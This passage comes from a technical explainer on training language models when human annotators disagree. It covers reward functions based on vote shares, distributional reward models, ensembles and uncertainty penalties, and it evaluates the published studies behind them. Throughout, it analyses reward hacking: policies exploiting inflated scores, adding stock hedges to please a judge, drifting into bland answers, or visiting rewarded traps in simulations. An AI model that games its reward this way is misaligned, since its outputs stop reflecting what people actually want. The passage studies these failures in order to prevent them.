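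The new reward removes the incentive to overstate the majority, but a policy can still earn a good reward by spreading its probabilities across the labels. On one item, 45% of people said that the second sentence follows from the first, 17% said that the text leaves it open, and 38% said that the two contradict each other. The untrained model gave contradiction 100%, which would earn 0.36 before multiplying by H. The trained policy gave the three labels 20%, 50% and 30%, which would earn 0.68. A policy that gave each label one third would have earned 0.84 without reading the sentences.

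Assigning equal probabilities to all answers cannot explain the trained policy's overall result. On the harder of the two datasets, equal probabilities had a distance from the votes of just under 0.31 in Nie and colleagues' test, while the policy's distance was 0.17 on its test items. The study does not report a stronger check, which would compare the policy with the best single set of probabilities for all items, such as the average vote shares.

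### A weight that mostly cancels

H is meant to give contested items more influence on training. But it scales the rewards for every response to an item equally, and GRPO's division cancels that scaling. An item with a 99 to 1 vote and three possible labels has an H of only about 0.05, yet it keeps nearly all its influence.

H has a large effect only on unanimous items, where it is zero. Every response to these items earns zero, so they provide no training signal. The policy must therefore learn from nearly unanimous items to be certain when everybody agrees.

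Comparing results with and without H does not show the benefit its purpose suggests. Annotators agreed unanimously on about 22% of the items in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online comments. Adding H increased the distance from their votes, from 0.449 to 0.465, and lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 60.0%. But it raised the F1 score that weights rare and common labels equally, from 0.54 to 0.59. On a speech dataset with a similar share of unanimous items, H slightly improved all three measures.

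On ChaosNLI, H should have had very little effect, because 100 people rarely agree completely. Yet the F1 score rose from 0.69 to 0.76, a larger gain than on either emotion dataset. Accuracy improved by about 20 test items. Each result comes from a single training run with only four responses per group, so chance could explain much of the difference. Most of the reduction in distance came from scoring the stated probabilities, with or without H.

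A developer who wants contested items to count for more can weight them after GRPO's division, as *RESTRAIN* does with its weighted answer keys, or show them to the policy more often.

### Matching confidence to disagreement

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, used a simpler reward for tasks with two labels. The policy chooses a label, explains its choice and states a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Part of the reward is

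1 − |stated share − vote share|

where both shares refer to the same label. On the 60/40 item, A with a confidence of 0.6 earns the full 1 and A with complete confidence earns 0.6. The majority's answer alone no longer earns the highest reward.

The other part comes from a language model that compares the policy's explanation with a reference. It depends mainly on justifying the label when people mostly agreed, and on identifying reasons for the disagreement when they were divided. On the 60/40 item, identifying those reasons accounts for five sevenths of the explanation reward.

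Before this stage, the researchers trained the policy on example explanations and confidences. The average error in the stated vote share for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters was:

| Training | Sarcasm | Positive or negative emotion | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, then a reward for the right label | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Explanations and confidences, without reinforcement learning | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
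| Full method | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

The full method was slightly more accurate than either alternative. But most of the improvement in the stated shares was already present after supervised training, so the reward contributed relatively little. Part of the remaining gain came from the different weighting that the full method used in its supervised stage.

The explanation reward could encourage stock expressions of doubt. The prompt recommends words such as "although" and "however", and even on a unanimous item, one seventh of this reward depends on identifying possible disagreement. A policy might learn to add that some readers could see the text differently, whether or not this applies. Lu and colleagues found that people gave the same score as the judge on 94.5% of 500 explanations, but they do not report whether agreement fell as the policy was trained to score higher with the judge.

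The confidence reward has another weakness: when an item has few votes, absolute error can favour overconfidence, like Manhattan distance in the competition described earlier. Here the problem affects training as well as evaluation. The datasets had three to six annotators per item. With three annotators, stating 100% on an 80/20 item earns slightly more on average than stating the true 80%.

Under squared error, the policy would do best by stating the true share, but only if the developer also removed GRPO's division. With the division, each vote above the stated share would change the policy about as much as each vote below it, and the policy would again move towards 100%. More votes per item would reduce the problem under either measure.

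## Reward models that output a spread of scores

A developer can make the reward reflect how people would split, instead of asking the policy to state it. A distributional reward model gives each response a spread of possible scores rather than a single number, and the developer can lower the reward of responses with a wide spread. Whether this is wise depends on why the spread is wide.

### Disagreement and model uncertainty

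A spread can be wide because people disagree about the response, or because the reward model's training data contained too few similar responses. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic (or model) uncertainty, as the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains.

More votes reduce model uncertainty but not disagreement. Suppose 60% of people like a response, and each vote counts as 1 if the person likes it and 0 if not. The votes have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 however many people vote, but the standard error of the measured share falls to 0.05 with 100 votes.

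A single variance can hide the difference. Suppose five reward models estimate the share of people who would like a response. In one case they give 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, and in another 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average is 60% both times. A vote drawn from a randomly chosen model's estimate also has the same variance both times, 0.24. That total has two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

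where p is a model's estimate. In the first case, disagreement between people accounts for nearly all of the 0.24. In the second, it accounts for 0.16, and differences between the models account for 0.08.

Model uncertainty is the more direct warning of reward hacking, because it marks scores that may be wrong. Suppose 100 equally good responses all deserve a score of 0.5. The highest score will be about 0.55 if the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, and about 1.0 if the standard deviation is 0.2. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, so it moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses with inflated scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists several earlier methods that penalise or filter out uncertain responses for this reason.

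A contested response's score can be much more reliable. After 100 votes, a reward of 0.6 describes people's approval well and leaves little error to exploit. Disagreement still matters indirectly, because a small bias can reverse a close vote, as in the earlier example of bulleted lists.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda-count result, also designed a reward model that measures disagreement. It gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

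Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Training looks for the means and deviations that make the recorded votes most probable. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the spread need not be a bell curve. Neither version tries to measure the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

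They tested both on the dataset described earlier, in which half the votes were about helpfulness and half about harm. To measure how far the votes conflicted, they calculated

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something other than the response, such as the question the annotator was answering. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness votes, 0.77 on the harmlessness votes and 0.53 on both together. The lower r² on the combined votes revealed the conflict, even though the model's data did not record which question each vote answered.

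The researchers then ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their spread, which for a bell curve is μ − 2.33σ. All the models in this table trained on both kinds of vote:

| Reward model and score | Harmful answer ranked first | More helpful reply identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate score levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
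| Separate score levels, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score works here because an answer that is helpful but harmful pleases one set of annotators and displeases the other, which gives it a wide spread. Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when answers were ranked by mean score, so part of the improvement only makes up for that gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested only the ranking of finished answers and did not train a policy on the 1st percentile. A policy trained that way might still find harmful answers with a narrow spread.

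### Why comparisons do not fix the spread

The preference probability depends only on the ratio of the gap between the two mean scores to their combined spread. If 60% of people prefer A, that ratio is 0.25, which could come from means 0.36 apart with standard deviations of 1 or means 3.6 apart with standard deviations of 10. A single pair also does not show which response has the wider spread. Comparisons with other responses can in principle settle that, but they can never fix the overall scale or the zero point. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that ordinary reward models have no fixed zero point either, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores.

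Fang and colleagues solved this by adding two labels, or anchors, to individual responses. One says whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing the two thresholds. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 69% of the time and the second 31% of the time has a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes the first 98% of the time and the second 2% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.24.

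Without anchors, the learned means and deviations were strongly correlated, so the deviations added little separate information. Anchors weakened the correlation and, for models trained on MultiPref, raised accuracy on one benchmark from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, one anchored version scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares.

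Adding a spread to a reward model is not enough to prevent hacking. In the experiment where majority labels led to hacking, policies trained on the bell-curve model without anchors also soon got worse, while those trained on the anchored versions did not.

The anchors may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the spread. Fang and colleagues took them from a strong external reward model or from language model judges, so the anchored models may have improved by learning from better judgments. These labels record whether a model's score passed a threshold, not how people disagreed, so the spread does not measure human disagreement alone.

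### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response, and the spread of their scores indicates model uncertainty. The spread mostly doesn't reflect disagreement between people. If every model trains on the same 60/40 votes, each should learn a score difference of about 0.41 between the two responses.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of responses. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same pairs, varying only the starting values and the order of the data. They then tested three ways of combining the five models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement, although random flips are closer to careless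 mistakes than to differences of opinion.

When the ensemble was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, the lowest-score and variance rules prevented hacking with or without flipped labels. Averaging did not prevent it when labels were flipped, because one member's inflated score can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the same two rules reduced hacking, and a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered performance.

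An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members had similar patterns of error. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the first stage of training onwards than when they differed only in the last. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble averages out independent errors but leaves the bias its members share. If the annotators favour longer replies, every member will learn that preference and the ensemble will show no uncertainty about it. A policy can exploit this kind of error across many contested items.

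### Reward functions that split like the voters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a set of complete reward functions instead of a spread around one score. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. On the 60/40 item, functions with a total weight of 0.6 would score A higher, and the rest would score B higher.

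A small set can come close to this. The number of functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developer will accept, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time, fitting each to the part of the vote shares that the earlier ones leave unexplained.

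On all four datasets tested, a set of two to four functions matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that only picks a winner could. The gains levelled off at about six functions. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a function that always picks A has a squared error of 0.16 on an item where 60% of votes favor A, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% directly. The main advantage of the set is that each function can train its own policy, so minority preferences are not averaged away.

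The functions may not correspond to real people. If two items both split 60/40, anonymous vote shares don't show whether the same people dissented on both, so a function may combine opinions that no single annotator holds together. Halpern and colleagues did not test for reward hacking. Each function still gives a response a single score, so a policy could exploit its errors as it could those of an ordinary reward model.

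### Diffusion reward models

A bell curve has one peak, but people's ratings of a contested response may form two clusters. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use a method from image generation that can produce a spread of any shape. In training, they mix a recorded rating r₀ with random noise ε:

r_t = √a_t × r₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε

As the step number t rises, a_t falls, so the noise gradually replaces the rating. A small network learns to predict the noise from r_t, t and a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Repeating the whole process 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters.

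The researchers compared these scores with several people's ratings of the same responses from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the Wasserstein distance from the human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was closer to the human ratings on the other two measures.

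On helpfulness, the model's scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses on which people differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of responses that received both low and high ratings. The clusters therefore partly reflect real disagreement, but they also often appear where people nearly agree. A wide spread may also mean only that the network could not predict people's ratings from the text.

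Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score barely improved the choice of the best response. With 32 candidates, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 57.8%. A policy that Wang and colleagues trained with the new reward model scored 74.8 on a chat benchmark, compared with 73.6 for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. They did not measure whether reward and response quality diverged during training.

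### Subtracting the spread from the reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ensemble rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the possible rewards worse but pays a KL penalty for departing from the reward model's spread. The reward in the worst case is

−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

This value approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest possible score as β approaches zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

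For simplicity, the paper sets β to the same value as in the policy's own KL penalty, although the two could differ. It also says the variance is useful only if it reflects model uncertainty. This condition makes a large difference for the response that 60% of people like. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, putting the individual votes into the formula reduces the reward from 0.60 to 0.04, while putting in the standard error after 100 votes reduces it only to about 0.57. The paper is theoretical and tests neither choice.

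The choice between subtracting the standard deviation and subtracting the variance also matters, because comparisons do not fix the scale of the scores. Doubling every mean and standard deviation doubles μ − kσ, so the ranking stays the same. But it quadruples the variance, so a penalty set at a fixed multiple of the variance doubles relative to the means.

### Discounting by annotator variance

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. With the weights chosen for its experiments, the score of an action is

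μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the three simulated annotators' scores.

The main test used a small grid in which an agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 0.1 for each step. A trap gave 4 points per visit, although the true objective penalised it. Without the discount, the agent visited the trap an average of 16.2 times late in training. Discounting by annotator variance alone reduced this to 9, by model uncertainty alone to 4, and by both to about 0. On a larger grid with three traps, the full method reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm.

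This is weak evidence about human disagreement, because the simulation made one annotator five times as erratic at the traps as elsewhere, so the annotators' variance marked the traps by design. On the larger grid, the agent's average reward was only 1.23, so it probably often avoided the traps without reaching the goal. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns on the small grid, but its figures of 9.1 and −4.0 give a gap of 13.1.

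The paper also tested the method on two simulated walking robots. On one, the discounted policy's return stayed near a reference value of 110, while standard methods reached about 350. The paper interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator, but its main evidence is the returns themselves.

Division also causes a problem when scores are negative. An action worth −4 with a total uncertainty of 1 gets a score of −2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, so a developer would have to choose one before using this method.

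### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Caution can also apply to groups of people. Halpern and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, among approaches that learn separate rewards for different groups. The policy then maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise, over policies, the minimum over groups g of the average of r_g

Suppose 60% of people give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other 40% do the reverse. A policy that answers A with probability q gives the groups average rewards of q and 1 − q. Maximizing the smaller of the two sets q at 0.5, so the policy gives each answer half the time. This preserves both answers, but the result would be the same if the groups were 98% and 2% of the population. A small group that rewards harmful replies, like the gameable users described earlier, could therefore have as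 much influence as everyone else.

Halpern and colleagues point out that such methods need fixed groups and may have too little data on some of them. The rule can also lead to compromise. If a third answer gives both groups 0.55, the policy will always choose it.

### Tests of hacking and tests of fit

Only some of these methods have faced a policy trained to maximise their scores:

| Method | Main source of the spread | What the researchers tested |
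|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Disagreement | Ranking of harmful and safe answers |
| Anchored bell curve | Disagreement and model judgments | Hacking during reinforcement learning |
| Ensemble | Model uncertainty | Hacking during reinforcement learning |
| Pairwise-calibrated set | Disagreement | Match to vote shares |
| Diffusion model | Both kinds of uncertainty | Match to ratings; benchmark scores after reinforcement learning |
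| Variance discounting | Both kinds of uncertainty | Trap visits and returns in simulations |

Some of the tests for hacking did not use people's judgments. Coste and colleagues used a reward model in place of human voters, and the study of variance discounting used simulated annotators. Fang and colleagues trained their anchored model on people's votes but used another reward model to score the resulting policies.

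### A reward for blandness

A penalty on disagreement can train a policy to produce a bland response instead of one that more people like. Suppose 60% of people like a response and 40% do not, so its mean score is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49. Nearly everyone finds a second response passable, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the reward is the mean minus 0.2 standard deviations, the contested response scores 0.60 − 0.098 = 0.502 and the bland one scores 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53.

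The bland response gets the higher reward at any penalty weight above about 0.13. At 0.4, the weight tested with the diffusion model, its reward would be 0.51 and the other response's would be 0.40. If the reward were instead the 1st percentile of a bell curve, the bland response would get 0.32 and the other would get −0.54.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even the narrow lead at a weight of 0.2 produces as strong an update as a wide one, as happens with a close vote. With no KL penalty, the policy will eventually give only bland responses, although they have the lower mean approval. It could also learn general ways to narrow the spread, such as avoiding firm recommendations, which would be a form of reward hacking caused by the measure meant to prevent it.

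Some developers might accept this result, because the bland response leaves fewer people badly dissatisfied. The same calculation is useful when 40% of people reject a response because it is dangerous. In the test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, disagreement often marked harmful answers, so caution helped. When people disagree about length or style, a wide spread gives no comparable reason to avoid a response. The spread does not show which kind of disagreement is behind it, and none of these studies measured whether penalizing a wide spread made responses blander.

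### Alternatives to penalising disagreement

A developer can penalise model uncertainty alone. If 100 people have voted on each response, subtracting 0.2 standard errors gives the contested response 0.590 and the bland one 0.548, so the more popular response wins. But this penalty can still favour the bland response when votes are scarce. With only two votes each, the bland one wins by 0.536 to 0.531, because estimating the average of a divided vote precisely takes more data.

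Model uncertainty can be estimated without counting votes by measuring how unusual a response is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty based on the distance between a response's internal features and those of responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty gives more weight to differences in directions where ordinary responses vary little. It can also discourage an unusually good response, and it may miss a bias towards a common feature, such as a bulleted list.

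Another option is to train a separate policy on each reward function in a pairwise-calibrated set. One policy could learn to give the contested response and another the alternative, so neither has to satisfy everyone. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, combining them into one, or choosing a policy at random according to the weights. Training several policies takes more compute than training one. Some of the reward functions may also represent extreme views, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme ones with a limited loss of calibration.

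The system can also ask users what they want and choose the policy that fits. This suits differences of taste, but Halpern and colleagues caution that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly sensitive questions. Including the stated preference in training prompts gives the policy the kind of clue that made targeted manipulation possible. A developer can reduce that risk by using the preference only to choose between already trained policies.
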